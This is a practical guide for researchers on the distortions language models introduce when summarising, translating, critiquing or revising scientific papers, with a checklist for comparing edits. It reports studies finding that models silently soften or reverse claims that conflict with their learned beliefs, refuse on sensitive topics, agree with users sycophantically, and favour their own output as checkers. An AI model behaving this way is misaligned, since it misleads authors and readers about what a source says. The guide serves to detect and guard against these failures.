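Models may write broad summaries partly because they rate broad claims as unusually credible. *Generics in science communication* reports that models rated generalised scientific conclusions higher than laypeople and experts did. The source text matters too. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a small study of a single model, found that in some fields the model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion.

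It therefore helps to give the model the full paper, not just the abstract. The request can also tell the model to keep each result's population, comparison, dose, duration and past tense. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that literature tools should also report how much they removed and whether a reader can recover it. Writers can approximate this by asking the model where in the paper each claim in the summary appears, then checking those passages.

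### When the text contradicts what the model has learned

Models also change claims that conflict with what they have learned. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by writing 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Paired documents were identical except that one made a claim the models accept and the other made a conflicting claim. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if the model added a separate note of disagreement.

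All 22 model versions tested were less faithful to the conflicting documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and was faithful to 66.7% of them. On sensitive topics such as health misinformation and social bias, Sonnet usually failed by refusing, which a user can at least see. Other models weakened "confirmed" to "claims", or reported the opposite of the source with no sign of the change.

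This silent reversal was rare in some models before the preference-alignment stage of post-training. On sensitive topics, Tulu-3 70B reversed 6.2% of the conflicting claims before that stage and 46.9% after it. In another model family, the base model preferred faithful summaries on these topics more strongly than the finished assistant did. Post-training therefore seems to cause much of the problem on sensitive topics. For arithmetic and ordinary facts, Zahraei and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to the models' own knowledge, most of which presumably comes from pretraining.

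Reversals may be much less common outside such controlled documents. In 4,592 responses to real posts containing health misinformation, the models silently reversed a claim only twice. When asked directly for a summary, they still misreported 37 to 46% of the posts, mostly by softening the claims.

A discovery that overturns an accepted view conflicts with what a model has learned, just as the false or harmful claims in the experiment did. Some readers might welcome corrections to those claims, but suppose a model trained only on older medical books had edited an early paper blaming stomach ulcers on a bacterium. If it had softened the claim or changed the cause back to stress, it would have made the paper agree with the literature and removed the reason to publish it.

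Novelty alone may carry less risk, since the gap was close to zero on questions where the models had no firm belief, including questions at the frontier of science. Disagreement also does not explain the routine changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's support for a finding and how the model's paraphrase changed that finding. The risk is greatest for a result that contradicts something well established, so researchers reporting such a result should check the main claim first after any edit.

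Instructing a model to be faithful does not work reliably. The instruction raised overall scores by a median of 8.8 points across 15 models but lowered the scores of five. It forbade any added opinion, which also ruled out the separate notes some models had used to disagree openly. A better request would tell the model to leave the claim unchanged and list any objections after the text. Asking a model to reason first did not help, and for Llama 3.1 70B it widened the gap from 26 to 41 points.

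### Translating

Translation models seem to handle plain negation well. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), they preserved it almost perfectly in a controlled set of sentences for most languages. Negative sentences in Chinese appeared to be an exception mainly because an automatic search for negation words missed antonyms, such as "unclear" for "not clear". These accounted for about 90% of the apparent failures.

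Replacing a negated word with an antonym can still change the meaning. Someone who is "not satisfied" may be indifferent rather than dissatisfied, and changing "not significant" to "insignificant" makes a statistical result sound like a judgement that the difference is unimportant.

Translation quality varies greatly with the language. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), physicians and interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's Spanish translations of 100 discharge instructions to be accurate. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* also found AI translations largely comparable to professional ones in Spanish, but inferior in Simplified Chinese, Somali and Vietnamese, with many errors that could affect patients' care.

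Language models also handle rare technical terms poorly. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested three commercial models on the Greek of Galen, an ancient physician. All three failed catastrophically on passages where more than 30% of the terms were rare, and the English was so fluent that anyone who could not read the Greek would miss the errors. Modern papers in widely used languages are much easier, but they can also contain rare terms, such as the name of a new method or species.

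Before a model translates a paper, the author can give it a list of technical terms with approved translations, and tell it to leave any other term whose translation is uncertain in the original language, with a guess in brackets. Somebody who reads both languages should then compare the results and conclusions in the two versions sentence by sentence.

### Checking an argument

Even when a model is asked to assess an argument and doesn't have to preserve its text, the author's claims can influence its answer. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) warn in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that post-training inclines models to agree with their users. This tendency is especially risky when researchers ask for criticism of an interpretation, because they may already be looking for confirmation.

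A model has less to agree with when the author asks a specific question. In the invented trial, "Does this show that regular use saves lives?" suggests an answer, so the author could instead ask "What else could explain the lower mortality among regular users?" The author needs to consider alternatives, such as regular users being in better general health, and could then check whether patients who took the placebo regularly also died less often.

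Sharpton and colleagues recommend testing a prompt on a case with a known answer. For an argument, this could mean planting a fault, such as a reversed inequality or a causal claim based on a correlation. If the model misses the fault, its approval of the real argument is little evidence that the argument is sound. If it finds the fault, it may still miss others. Asking for a list of problems is also safer than asking for a corrected argument, since a model that repairs a weak step may do so by changing the conclusion.

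### Comparing the text before and after

Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, separates the parts of a manuscript that a revision must preserve from those it may improve. Evidence and the agreed claims come first, then the journal's requirements, then style. A word limit is therefore no reason to delete a necessary qualification. Rudkin does not test whether the framework improves papers, but it provides a sound basis for a check:

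1. **Record the claims.** Before the edit, write down the main claims with the qualifications they need.
2. **Mark every change.** Use a word processor's comparison function, because a chatbot's output usually does not show what it altered.
3. **Compare each changed sentence with its original**, using the table below.
4. **Search the original for its qualifiers**, such as "not", "may", "some" and "among", and find the counterpart of each in the new text. This also catches sentences that the edit removed.
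5. **Restore or decide.** For each difference in meaning, ask Rudkin's question: "what exact evidence licences this wording?" If there is none, restore the original. If there is, the change is still a revision of the paper's content, and the author has to approve it as one.

| Compare | What should stay the same | Example of a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Negations | What the sentence denies | "did not significantly reduce" becomes "had no effect on" |
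| Quantifiers | How many cases the claim covers | "some streams" becomes "all streams" |
| Direction of effect | Which side is higher, and compared with what | "lower than with placebo" becomes "lower with placebo" |
| Numbers | Values, units, intervals and precision | "roughly 1.5 percent" becomes "exactly 1.5 percent" |
| Hedges | How strongly the author commits to the claim | "was associated with" becomes "led to" |
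| Scope | Population, dose, period and conditions | "adults over 65" becomes "adults" |

Someone has to read the original and edited sentences and check whether one could be true while the other is false, because a word search alone can miss a changed claim. The edit from "did not significantly reduce" to "had no effect on" kept a negative word, and so did the edit that reversed the argument about self-driving cars.

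### What a second model can add

A second model can do this comparison quickly, but it may approve a changed claim when the text around it has changed too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always". Four models then judged whether the new passage kept the meaning of the original. In one version only the planted words differed, and in another a model had also reworded everything except the altered sentence. The table shows the percentage of altered passages that each model wrongly approved.

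| Checking model | Only the planted change | Surroundings reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45 | 79 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 78 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 | 23 | 0 |

The checklist required the models to check factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and cause. Without it, DeepSeek noticed one change from "often" to "always" but called it minor and approved the passage. DeepSeek corrected this error of judgment when the checklist stated the standard.

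The experiment does not show how many good edits a checker with this list would reject. Every acceptable version that Kaliutau included differed from the original only in its heading, so a model that objected to any substantial rewording would have scored well. The checker is therefore better suited to selecting sentences for a person to read. Suppose an edit makes 200 changes, of which ten alter a claim, and the checker catches nine of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The author then has about 19 changes to examine closely, but one altered claim remains among the 181 or so changes that the checker passed.

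A checker from another company is preferable, because models tend to favour their own output. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a second provider's model checks each edit without access to the first checker's verdict. If two checkers each miss 10% of altered claims, both will miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but the full 10% if they miss the same ones. Sharpton and colleagues therefore treat agreement between models as weak evidence and disagreement as a reason to check the claim.

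The editing and checking models are most likely to miss the same error when an edit has moved an unusual finding toward common belief, since both may have learned that belief from similar text. A checker that sees only the two versions also cannot tell whether the original was right. If the author wrote "no effect" when the trial had found only a non-significant difference, a faithful edit will preserve the mistake.
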